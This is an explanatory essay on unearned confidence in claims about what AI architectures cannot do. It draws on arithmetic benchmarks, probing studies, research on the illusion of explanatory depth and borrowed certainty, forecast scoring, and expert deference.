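# Unearned confidence about what AI architectures cannot do, and its cost for forecasting

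## What "AI cannot do this" can mean

A limit claim, such as "language models cannot reason," is a statement that some kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot do a task, not just that it doesn't do it yet. Some limit claims rest on a mathematical proof or a careful experiment, but many rest on the speaker's impression that experts have already settled the matter. The difference matters for forecasting because a person who is certain that AI cannot do something assigns it a probability near zero and plans accordingly.

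### The systems in question

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, coded as numbers, passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies a simple non-linear rule. Developers normally set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

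A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It processes text as tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a design that passes text through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. Within these layers, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on information from earlier positions.

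A model with 28 layers gets 28 layers of computation for its next token, whether the question is easy or hard. This limit might hurt its performance on long addition. People add from right to left and carry as they go, but a model that answers straight away usually has to write the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry from the far right of the number. A chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can read back as working memory, loosens the limit because a longer chain allows more computation.

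### Four readings of one sentence

The sentence "language models cannot do arithmetic" could mean that today's models fail at arithmetic, that a particular training method will not produce the skill, that the transformer architecture cannot do arithmetic with any training method, or that no computer can. People easily shift between these meanings, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

A claim about today's models needs only a test, provided the tester names the models, the prompt and the date. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two random numbers and "write just the answer", with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that did its own adding. Most mistakes were carrying errors or misalignments, in which the model in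 effect shifted one number sideways before adding. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold three digits each.

Such results go out of date quickly. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026, *Sketchpad*) gave newer models 220 problems, with their reasoning settings on high: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Bie and colleagues used different prompts, so comparing the two sets of scores does not measure progress directly. But in late 2026, a flat claim that language models cannot do arithmetic is defensible only if it refers to very long sums.

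To show that a training method is at fault, a researcher has to keep the network the same and change the training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a two-layer transformer. Trained in the standard way on pairs of four-digit numbers and their products, the network got fewer than 1% of new products right, and a twelve-layer version did no better. The two-layer network got stuck after learning the outer digits of the product and never learned the middle ones, which depend on many digit pairs at once. The same network reached 100% when the training data included the worked steps at first and a few were removed at each pass, until only question and answer remained. A second method, which trained the network to predict the running sum behind each digit as well as the product, reached 99%.

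That result supports a limit claim about one training recipe and refutes the same claim about the architecture, at least for four-digit numbers. The claim about the architecture is a claim of a structural limit, meaning one that follows from a system's design and that more data, computing power or training of the same kind would not remove. One working example is enough to refute such a claim. Failed tests can't establish it, however many there are, because a different set of weights might succeed. Establishing it requires a proof that states its assumptions about size, numerical precision and input length.

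*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that gave two small transformers new abilities without training them. The agent computed new weights and wrote them into the existing layers as extra attention heads and neurons. The altered models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits directly, scoring 100.0% on the lengths that the originals could not handle, although the agent had been able to run them only on numbers of up to six digits. Ordinary training of a small add-on, with the same budget, reached at most 2.1%. However, the additions include switches and high-precision arithmetic that a standard model lacks, and companion models for addition can fail when five to eight columns in a row each sum to nine. The result refutes the claim that transformers cannot multiply long numbers, but leaves open whether a fixed network can be exact at every length.

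The last reading is that no computer can do the task. This is false of arithmetic, which a pocket calculator can do, but true of some other tasks. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A claim of this kind needs a proof about computation in general, and such a proof applies to every AI system that runs on a computer, whatever its design.

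Specialists also switch between meanings of "cannot". The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists arithmetic errors among the "fundamental limits" of LLM reasoning. A few lines later, it lists proposed remedies that include writing the digits in reverse order and better training data, which could not remove a structural limit.

### Where the system ends

The answer also depends on whether "the AI" means the bare network, the network with a chain of thought, or the network with tools such as a code interpreter. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) summarizes the common finding that language models generally fail to multiply numbers of several digits without a chain of thought. This was true for years of the models that companies released, but the two multiplication experiments show that it is too broad as a rule about bare networks.

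A model usually does better when the system being tested includes a chain of thought or tools, but not always. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model in Mohsenvand's comparison, solved 23 of the 220 problems without a chain of thought and only 3 with one, because it rambled until it reached its token limit. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and that its remaining errors came from not calling the tool or from miscopying the result.

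Whether a language model should get credit for work it does with a tool depends on what someone wants to know. Mohsenvand points out that a tool moves the computation outside the network, and a scientist who studies networks has good reason to exclude tools, but a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will do a company's accounts has no reason to. It is a mistake to establish a limit for the bare network and then apply it to the whole product.

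### A published specimen

In the essay *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, May 2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that a language model cannot know when it is "hallucinating" (producing fluent falsehoods) because "it cannot represent truth in the first place". Quattrociocchi's team asked 50 people and six LLMs to rate the credibility of news sources and justify each rating. The ratings were often similar, but Quattrociocchi reports that the models' justifications followed patterns in language, whereas people considered external facts, earlier events and their own experience.

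This is evidence about six models on one task, and even there the contrast with people is less clear than the essay makes it. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, a summary of the research by Quattrociocchi's own university, Sapienza University of Rome, describes people as relying on "rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria". *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote, presents its results as "suggesting" a shift towards pattern-based approximation, whereas the magazine essay says "cannot".

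The essay's "cannot" is a claim about architecture. It does not compare training methods or make a claim about computers in general. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the argument at length in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, in which the model separates likely continuations from unlikely ones but never true from false. They argue that neither greater scale nor added tools changes this. The weak step is inferring what a network computes internally from the format of its output. A network that outputs probabilities for the next token may or may not compute, somewhere in its layers, a signal of whether a statement is correct.

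Researchers can look for such a signal with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" to models' own answers and trained probes to detect whether that word was correct. Because the cases were balanced, the probes could not rely on the length or style of an answer. The probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one test set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, across three small models.

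That signal is modest, and other work suggests it is also patchy. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) attributes such signals mainly to the recall of stored knowledge, and its detectors did little better than guessing on some hallucinations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the signals are reliable mostly for recalled facts and break down when a model has to work out intermediate results. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that probes transfer between similar tasks but not dissimilar ones. These findings fit the claim that current models represent truth badly, but not the claim that AI cannot represent it.

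Quattrociocchi could reply that representing truth takes more than an internal signal that correlates with it, perhaps beliefs whose correctness depends on the world. That is a respectable philosophical position, but the experiment with 50 people does not support it either. The essay also denies that a model can check its output against the world. That depends on what counts as part of the system, since a model connected to a search engine can do so, at least in the everyday sense.

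### Earned confidence and borrowed certainty

Quattrociocchi has experiments and an argument to support that sentence, even if it is flawed, but someone who repeats it may have neither. Earned confidence is backed by grounds the speaker can state, or by an identifiable source that has such grounds and is reliable on the question. Borrowed certainty rests on the belief that experts know something, when the speaker doesn't know which experts or what their grounds are. It is useful to ask who "they" are when someone makes the typical claim that "they've shown these things can't really reason."

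By contrast, someone who thinks AI probably won't run a company by 2030, and puts the chance at 15%, is expressing ordinary doubt. They reached that estimate without imagining a proof that AI can't do it.

Trust in a doctor is different too. Few patients could explain why an antibiotic works, but they can name the doctor, the doctor has examined them, and bad prescriptions tend to come to light. Trust in the engineer who signs off a bridge is similar. People know most things by relying on others who know more, and the definition of earned confidence allows for this. A reader who names Quattrociocchi's essay as the source is better placed than one who cites "the experts", but still has to ask whether the essay is reliable on this particular point.

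Overconfidence in one's own reasoning can feel the same as borrowed certainty, but it is easier to criticize. Suppose someone argues that LLMs only predict the next word, that arithmetic takes calculation, and that LLMs therefore cannot do arithmetic. The argument is bad, but a critic can see it and attack it. Someone with borrowed certainty gives no argument, so a critic can only challenge their belief that one exists somewhere.

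Confidence can be unearned even when the claim is true. Suppose someone insists that no AI will ever be able to tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop, because "scientists proved it". Scientists did prove it, but if the speaker could not name Turing, a textbook or anyone else who would know, their confidence is unearned until they look it up, which would take one search. The same habit would have made them just as certain that no AI can multiply, if they had heard that scientists proved that.

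A harder case is a software tester who has watched models for years and can sense which tasks they will fail, but can't explain how. The tester isn't relying on imagined experts, so this confidence is not borrowed. Whether it is earned depends on the tester's record. A tester who has made forty such predictions and got thirty-five right can state grounds that others can check. Without a record, the hunch is neither earned nor borrowed, so the two terms do not cover every case.

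### Scoring a forecast

Checking a forecaster's record requires stated probabilities and a way to score them. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

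Suppose AI systems fail at five tasks today and will master one of them within a year. One forecaster is sure that the architecture rules out all five, and gives each task a 1% chance of being mastered in that time. Another gives each a 20% chance. Their logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Forecast for each task | Brier, task mastered | Brier, task not mastered | Brier, average of five | Log, task mastered | Log, task not mastered | Log, average of five |
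|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.196 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.160 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The confident forecaster does better on four tasks out of five and still loses overall, narrowly on the Brier score and heavily on the log score. A good forecast needs more than calibration, though. The 20% forecaster is perfectly calibrated here without any idea which task will be solved. A third person who gave 60% to the right task and 10% to each of the others would average 0.04 on the Brier score.

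If the first forecaster had read "cannot" literally and said 0%, the average Brier score would barely change, from 0.196 to 0.2. The average log score would be infinite, and would stay infinite no matter how many correct forecasts followed.

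## Why people feel they know what they think experts know

People who take their certainty from others often do not notice that they cannot give the reasons for it. Psychologists have studied a closely related failure for more than twenty years, in which people's sense of understanding something often depends on cues that have little to do with what they know.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

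In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood a range of devices, before and after trying to explain a few of them. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They then tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

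In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Gareth Cook, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman says that people's first ratings of their own understanding averaged around the middle of the scale. The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this gap the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. One likely reason is that people find out at once whether they can recall a capital, but they don't test their feeling of knowing how a zipper works until somebody asks for the steps.

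Part of the illusion may come from confusing what a thing is used for with how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, showed 329 undergraduates pictures of 41 devices and asked how well they understood how each one works. Half the students saw the devices whole, and the other half saw them with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its hood open. Students who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, against 4.22 for those who saw the parts, and the gap appeared for every device except the spray bottle. In a second experiment, without pictures, people who had just answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than people who had answered questions about functions.

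Zemla and Corral also describe an earlier experiment in which people who explained how a political policy works lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but people who listed reasons for the policy did not. Someone defending a claim about what an AI architecture cannot do will often list reasons, and can do so at length without finding out that they don't know the mechanism.

Confusing how to use a thing with how it works cannot fully explain the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil explained in detail how a ballpoint pen works before participants first rated their own understanding, so the participants had seen what kind of understanding the question was about, and they still overrated themselves. The illusion also appeared, though perhaps a little more weakly, for earthquakes and tides, which have no function to confuse with a mechanism.

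*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies with preregistered designs and analyses. People who tried to explain one thing then reported knowing less about quite different things. For example, trying to explain how a zipper works lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. The usual account of the illusion, that trying to explain something exposes gaps in what a person knows about it, doesn't easily explain this result, because trying to explain a zipper exposes no gaps about snow. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, as Meyers and colleagues acknowledge. If so, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much someone overrated their understanding of a particular item.

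Other evidence does not depend on a second rating. In a study that Zemla and Corral cite, most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. In another, fewer than half of the participants could pick out the one accurate drawing of a US penny from a set of fifteen. People's knowledge of very familiar things is therefore patchy, whatever best explains the falling ratings.

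If this carries over to AI, people who use chatbots every day are likely to overrate their understanding of how chatbots work, because they know how to use them. But the illusion may be weaker for AI, because Rozenblit and Keil's participants initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts, and a language model has none. Many people would readily admit that they don't understand transformers, but they could still be sure about what transformers cannot do if they think someone else understands how transformers work.

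### When scientists understand a glowing rock

Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb ran four experiments to test whether other people's knowledge affects a person's own sense of understanding. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (Sloman and Rabb, 2016) reports the experiments, and Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives the sample sizes and most of the averages. In total, 676 people took part online and read short reports of invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows or a weather system that rains helium. Some reports said that scientists understood the phenomenon and others said that scientists did not yet understand it, but none explained how it worked.

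In the first experiment, 69 participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon at 2.42 out of 7 on average when scientists understood it and 1.79 when scientists did not. Since the reports contained no explanation in either case, Sloman and Rabb concluded that people fail to separate their own knowledge from knowledge held elsewhere in their community. They call this the community-of-knowledge hypothesis.

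Two of the experiments tested less interesting explanations. People might feel social pressure to say that they understand what others understand, or they might misread the question and rate how understandable the phenomenon is. In the third experiment, Sloman and Rabb told some of the 244 participants that phenomena of this kind were easy to understand and told others that they were hard. People should feel less pressure to claim that they understand something hard, and if they were rating how understandable it is, they should give it a lower rating. The scientists' knowledge had the same effect in both groups. The fourth experiment, with 257 participants, tested whether people mistook the description for an explanation. Sloman and Rabb shortened the descriptions and reminded readers that a description explains nothing. Participants still rated their own understanding higher when scientists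 understood the phenomenon (2.10 on average) than when they did not (1.90).

The second experiment, with 106 participants, added a condition in which scientists understood the phenomenon but could not share their knowledge because it was a government secret. The average rating was 1.93 when scientists understood and were free to share, 1.77 when the knowledge was secret and 1.63 when scientists did not understand. Sloman and Rabb report that the effect does not occur when the explanation is secret. But 1.77 is about halfway between the other two averages, so the experiment may have been too small to distinguish an effect half as large from no effect.

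If access does matter, it may help explain borrowed certainty, because people who say "they've proved it" usually imagine a proof in a journal, where anyone could look it up. Zemla and Corral cite studies of a similar effect, in which people believed they understood things better when they had access to information, for instance on the internet. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) expect such illusions to grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get. They infer this from the earlier studies and did not run a new test.

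All these averages are near the bottom of the scale. Participants typically reported hardly any understanding of the phenomenon, though slightly more when scientists understood it. The gap between the two main conditions was 0.63 points in the first experiment, 0.30 in the second and 0.20 in the fourth.

Later work extended the result to other subjects and another country. In *How Others Drive Our Sense of Understanding of Policies*, Rabb, Han and Sloman used policy proposals instead of invented science, with a total of 1,767 participants. People again reported more understanding when experts understood how a policy works. In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020) report that American liberals and conservatives responded equally. They then tested the effect in China to see whether it would differ in a society that psychologists regard as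 more collectivist.

Fullerton and colleagues recruited Chinese college students through WeChat groups and gave each student six invented reports, three about nature and three about economics. The researchers removed unusable responses, leaving 213 of the 322 students in the main analysis. The average rating was 2.88 for phenomena that experts had explained and 2.60 for those they had not. The data are rough because students answered much faster than the researchers expected and the results varied from item to item. The effect was large for the glowing rock (3.30 against 2.59) but small and reversed for the helium rain (2.38 against 2.67).

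### The missing baseline

Being told that experts understand something might raise people's ratings of their own understanding, or being told that experts do not understand it might lower them. Either effect would produce a gap between the two conditions. Distinguishing them requires a neutral condition in which people are told nothing about the experts. The Chinese study had such a condition, but Sloman and Rabb's experiments did not.

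Fullerton and colleagues predicted that neutral reports would get the same ratings as reports of expert ignorance, reasoning that nobody understands a new phenomenon until someone explains it. Instead, neutral reports averaged 2.78, which was significantly higher than the 2.60 for expert ignorance but not significantly different from the 2.88 for expert understanding. The researchers took this as a sign that people start with a higher sense of understanding and lose some of it when they learn that experts are stumped. However, they thought their data too weak to rule out that expert understanding also increases it somewhat.

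*The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* reports a much larger test, with 1,080 participants in three experiments. It repeats the original design, adds a neutral condition, and covers both policy proposals and new scientific phenomena. In every experiment, people rated their understanding lower when experts did not understand than in the other two conditions, which did not differ from each other. The paper's subtitle describes the effect as "a contagious sense of incomprehension".

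This result agrees with the Chinese one and comes from more participants than Sloman and Rabb's four experiments combined. There is no longer good evidence that hearing "experts understand this" makes people feel they understand it better, though a very small increase could have gone undetected. This weakens the simplest explanation of borrowed certainty, in which hearing that experts have settled a question gives people a new feeling of understanding.

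Another possible explanation is that people assume by default that somebody understands a phenomenon, and lose their own sense of understanding only when they learn that nobody does. The wording of the neutral reports in China makes this plausible. The report on the glowing rock did not mention whether anyone could explain it, but it named a geology journal, three researchers and their plans for further experiments. Readers could easily have assumed that these researchers roughly understood it.

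If that is right, borrowed certainty does not depend on reading a headline about a proof or hearing an expert speak, because people already assume that somebody has worked it out. This would also explain why the "they" in "they've shown it can't reason" is so often vague, since the speaker may never have had anyone particular in mind.

But a more mundane explanation fits the same averages. People in the neutral condition may be rating their own vague ideas of how a rock might glow, since they know that some things glow in the dark. People who learn that geologists cannot explain this rock have good evidence that their own idea is wrong, so it is reasonable for them to give a lower rating. If so, people aren't borrowing a sense of understanding from experts, and the experiments measure how they respond to evidence about a question's difficulty.

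To decide between these accounts, researchers could ask people in the neutral condition whether they think anyone understands the phenomenon. If people feel they understand it because they presume somebody does, those who answer yes should rate their own understanding higher than those who answer no. The averages alone cannot settle which account is right, but on either account they suggest that telling people nobody understands the phenomenon has more effect than telling them somebody does.

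In the secrecy experiment, secrecy may also have lowered people's ratings, rather than expert knowledge raising them, because secrecy removes the usual expectation that an explanation is available. Sloman and Rabb had no neutral condition, so their data cannot show which happened.

### Many reports of one study

People also judge a claim by how many sources agree on it, which makes sense only if the sources are at least partly independent. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil tested whether people take this into account. Participants read several reports that reached the same conclusion, and the reports drew on either different primary sources or a single one. They were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even when they had just said that agreement among independent sources is more believable.

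Five articles about one study can be much weaker evidence than five independent studies. Suppose a study is three times as likely to report that language models fail at some kind of reasoning if the limit is real as it is if the limit is not real. Someone who starts at even odds and reads five independent studies that all report failure should multiply the odds by 3 five times, which gives 243 to 1, or a 99.6% probability that the limit is real. Someone who reads five articles about one such study should multiply the odds by 3 only once, which gives 75%. Five separate studies that all used the same faulty test would give a probability somewhere in between.

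Quattrociocchi's magazine essay on human and artificial intelligence, the university's summary and the journal article all rest on the same comparison of people with six models. A reader who came across all three, and perhaps some news stories based on them, might remember that "study after study" had found the same thing.

In a follow-up, *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022), Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes argued that people are often unsure whether the primary sources behind different reports are independent. The illusion appeared when this was unclear, but when the researchers made the independence plain, people trusted independent sources more than repetitions of one source. So people seem able to discount repetition when they can recognise it, which makes the original result look less like poor reasoning. Press coverage of AI research does not always make repetition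 easy to recognise, since a journalist may write that "researchers have found" something without making clear that last week's story was about the same paper.

### Explanations with technical words in them

Someone who asks why AI cannot do something may get an answer full of technical terms. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) report nine experiments, with 6,698 participants, on how such terms affect people who do not know the subject.

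The first experiment used circular explanations, which restate the fact they should explain. One was about candy that gives off sparks when crushed. The plain version said, "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Adding such jargon raised the average satisfaction rating by 0.68 points, from about 2.8. Complete explanations in plain words, which went through each step between cause and effect, averaged about 4.4 in a parallel experiment. The jargon therefore raised satisfaction by roughly two-fifths of the difference between an empty explanation and a full one.

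Adding jargon to circular explanations had no reliable effect on how comprehensible people found them, and replacing plain words with jargon made them less comprehensible. Adding jargon to complete explanations made them no more satisfying, and replacing plain words with it made them less satisfying. Both changes made complete explanations harder to follow.

Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. The people they asked rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and this difference accounted for much or all of the extra satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but it did so for complete explanations as well as circular ones, so this effect cannot by itself explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

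In two of the experiments, the circular explanations became more satisfying even with invented terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". One of these experiments presented the explanations as social media posts, which is closer to how people come across claims about AI.

The common argument that language models cannot reason because they are autoregressive next-token predictors has the same form as the circular explanations. "Autoregressive" means that the model computes each token from the tokens before it, so the argument amounts to claiming that language models cannot reason because they are language models. It doesn't explain why a system that works this way could not reason. There are serious attempts to explain this, but a reader who mistakes the word "autoregressive" for an explanation will not look for them.

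Jargon also made people more optimistic about their own ability to explain. In an experiment with 512 participants, people read a circular explanation of a phenomenon and estimated how highly others would rate their own explanation of it. Their estimates were higher when what they read contained jargon. They then wrote their explanations. Among the 374 people whose answers the researchers analyzed further, only 22.3% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any jargon. Writing an explanation lowered people's estimates, and later researchers might use this effect as a remedy.

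Cruz and Lombrozo also expected people who had read jargon to overestimate how others would judge their explanations, but when 421 new participants judged them, the writers had underestimated themselves in every condition. An inflated feeling of understanding is not always the same as ordinary overconfidence. People who read jargon but did not reproduce it could not tell beforehand which of their explanations would do well, and their estimates began to track the judges' ratings only after they had written something. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a fresh test.

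It can also be reasonable to be satisfied with words one does not understand. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that readers may treat jargon as a placeholder for knowledge that other people have, and in several of their experiments it made people more willing to defer to experts. A patient who hears a doctor name an unfamiliar disease is right to be reassured that somebody knows what it is. This justification is harder to apply to the invented words, because no expert knew what "dryholysis" meant.

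### From a feeling of understanding to a forecast

None of these experiments asked people what AI cannot do, so applying their results to confidence about AI's limits is an inference. Some parts of that inference are weaker than others.

The experiments on the illusion of consensus are the closest match because they measured confidence in a conclusion. The community-of-knowledge experiments measured how well people felt they understood something, and a rise from 1.8 to 2.4 on a seven-point scale is far from certainty. People can also be certain without feeling that they understand. Someone may say, "I couldn't follow the mathematics, but mathematicians proved that these systems can't plan." That person has no illusion about their own understanding, but if they cannot say which mathematicians, their certainty is still borrowed, and asking them how well they understand language models would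 not reveal it.

The experiments also give no reason to expect this habit to favor claims about what AI cannot do. Someone who presumes that experts understand a subject might be just as sure that AI companies know how to build a machine that can do any job, and might find "recursive self-improvement" as satisfying an explanation as "autoregressive". If more people are sure that AI cannot do certain things than are sure that it soon will, the difference must have another cause.

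A simple survey could test whether people borrow their certainty from what they think experts know. It would describe a task that AI systems fail at today and ask for the probability that some system will do it within three years. Before answering, one group would read that researchers have proved a limit, a second would read that researchers do not know whether there is one, and a third would read nothing about researchers. Everyone would then say whether they think experts have settled the question, which experts those are, and what they found. If borrowed certainty is common, many people in the third group should give probabilities near zero, say that experts have settled the question, and be unable to name a source. If most people who give the lowest probabilities can give grounds for them, or do not think experts have settled the question, their confidence must come from somewhere else.

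## What experts believe about AI's limits and when to rely on them

Everyone relies on experts, so it may seem unfair to criticize people for doing so about AI. *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher Hardwig (1985), is a well-known defense of relying on experts. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, without having the evidence for either. Hardwig struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, and so doubts that any amount of study would help with relativity.

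Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe an answer without having the evidence for it, or even being able to follow that evidence, if they have good reasons to think that someone who has investigated the question has good reasons to believe it. Someone who refused to rely on anybody would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because there is too much for one person to check. Hardwig even argues that a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and then make their own diagnosis.

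But this defense has conditions. People can trust a friend who trusts a journalist who trusts a scientist, but the chain "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". People also cannot rationally defer to experts if they don't know who the experts are and have no way to find out. Someone who says "they've shown it can't reason" without any idea who "they" are is in that position. Tracing the claim to a survey of researchers is better, but a survey collects opinions, so the chain is sound only if some of those researchers have evidence of a limit.

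Hardwig also holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Forecasters have to side with Almassi in practice, since they should change the probability they give a claim when they learn that a reliable person believes it. It is difficult, however, to know how reliable that person is.

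### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. In Goldman's sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions about it, which is different from having a reputation for expertise. Goldman gives the example of someone relaxing in a parked car with closed eyes, who hears a stranger describe the passing traffic. The descriptions seem trustworthy until the listener looks up and sees the stranger's blindfold, which the listener can notice without knowing anything about the traffic.

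Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. A novice could apply these to the claim that larger language models of today's kind will never match human intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, believes something close to this, and the heads of several AI companies do not.

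A novice can't check the technical premises of either side's arguments, but can often check whether the conclusion follows. For example, an argument about what today's models get wrong does not support the conclusion that AI will never get it right. A novice can also notice whether one side answers the other's objections. Goldman treats answering objections as an indirect sign of expertise, but it is fallible because some people are just better at debating.

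Agreement from other experts adds little evidence for a claim if they would have agreed whether or not it was true, for instance because they all accept one respected colleague's opinion. The number of experts who agree is therefore less informative than it seems, just as five articles about the same study provide little more evidence than one.

Credentials don't help much in deciding which expert to believe. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about whether language models understand what they produce.

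People usually apply the test of interests to AI companies, which profit when investors expect rapid progress. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models. In *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's own website, Brodsky interviews an IBM researcher who doubts that larger neural networks are enough and favors combining neural networks with explicit rules. The article also describes IBM's work on that combination. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but they leave a novice with few disinterested experts to rely on.

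Track records are the most promising test of whether to rely on an expert. A novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Non-experts can check many claims about AI's limits too. For example, anyone with a calculator can check whether a model has multiplied two numbers correctly. But a claim that AI will "never" do something can only be proved wrong, so a sceptic can build a good record only by making predictions with dates.

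Some philosophers are less hopeful than Goldman. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the search for a solution. That would be hard on a patient who has to choose between two treatments. Forecasters have an easier job, because if the tests don't show which of two experts to trust, they can give a probability between the experts' estimates.

### Building AI and predicting it

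Knowing how to build AI might not help much in predicting it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of expert judgment, and Gary Klein, a psychologist from a rival tradition, studied its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has practiced in it for a long time with good feedback. Experienced firefighters and chess players meet these conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally do not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

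An engineer who trains neural networks may run hundreds of experiments a year and often learns within days whether a change has helped. With that much feedback, the engineer's hunch about the next experiment may deserve a lot of trust. The same engineer gets almost no feedback on claims about what language models will never do, because it can take years to find out whether they were right, and the methods may have changed completely by then.

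People inside AI companies have the advantage of seeing new models before anyone else. This should help them predict the next six months, but it is less clear that it helps with the next twenty years.

### The survey behind "most researchers agree"

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to the report's summary, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI) "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The 76% figure is often repeated in discussions of expert opinion. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of whom were students; 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research.

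The respondents were volunteers who chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, so the 76% is presumably a share of those who picked AGI. Slightly over 55% of respondents answered on reasoning and 31% on AI with a physical body. If the share for AGI was in about the same range, between 150 and 260 people answered on it.

The report itself warns about this kind of self-selection. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. But only 36% of the respondents, about 170 people, chose that theme, and people who worry about hype may have been more likely to choose it. The chapter concludes that respondents found the current perception overblown. Most of them probably meant that, although anyone who thinks the public underestimates AI would also have disagreed. A majority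 also supported a public collection of predictions about AI's capabilities, with regular checks of their accuracy, which would supply the track records that Goldman's novice needs.

The question about AGI is narrower than it appears. A respondent who thought scaling had a 20% chance of leading to AGI could reasonably have chosen "unlikely". "Scaling" also excludes new methods, including small changes to existing ones. The reported wording has no deadline, and the survey did not ask what evidence respondents had. Another chapter of the same report, on AI with a physical body, says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building such systems with human-level performance or better.

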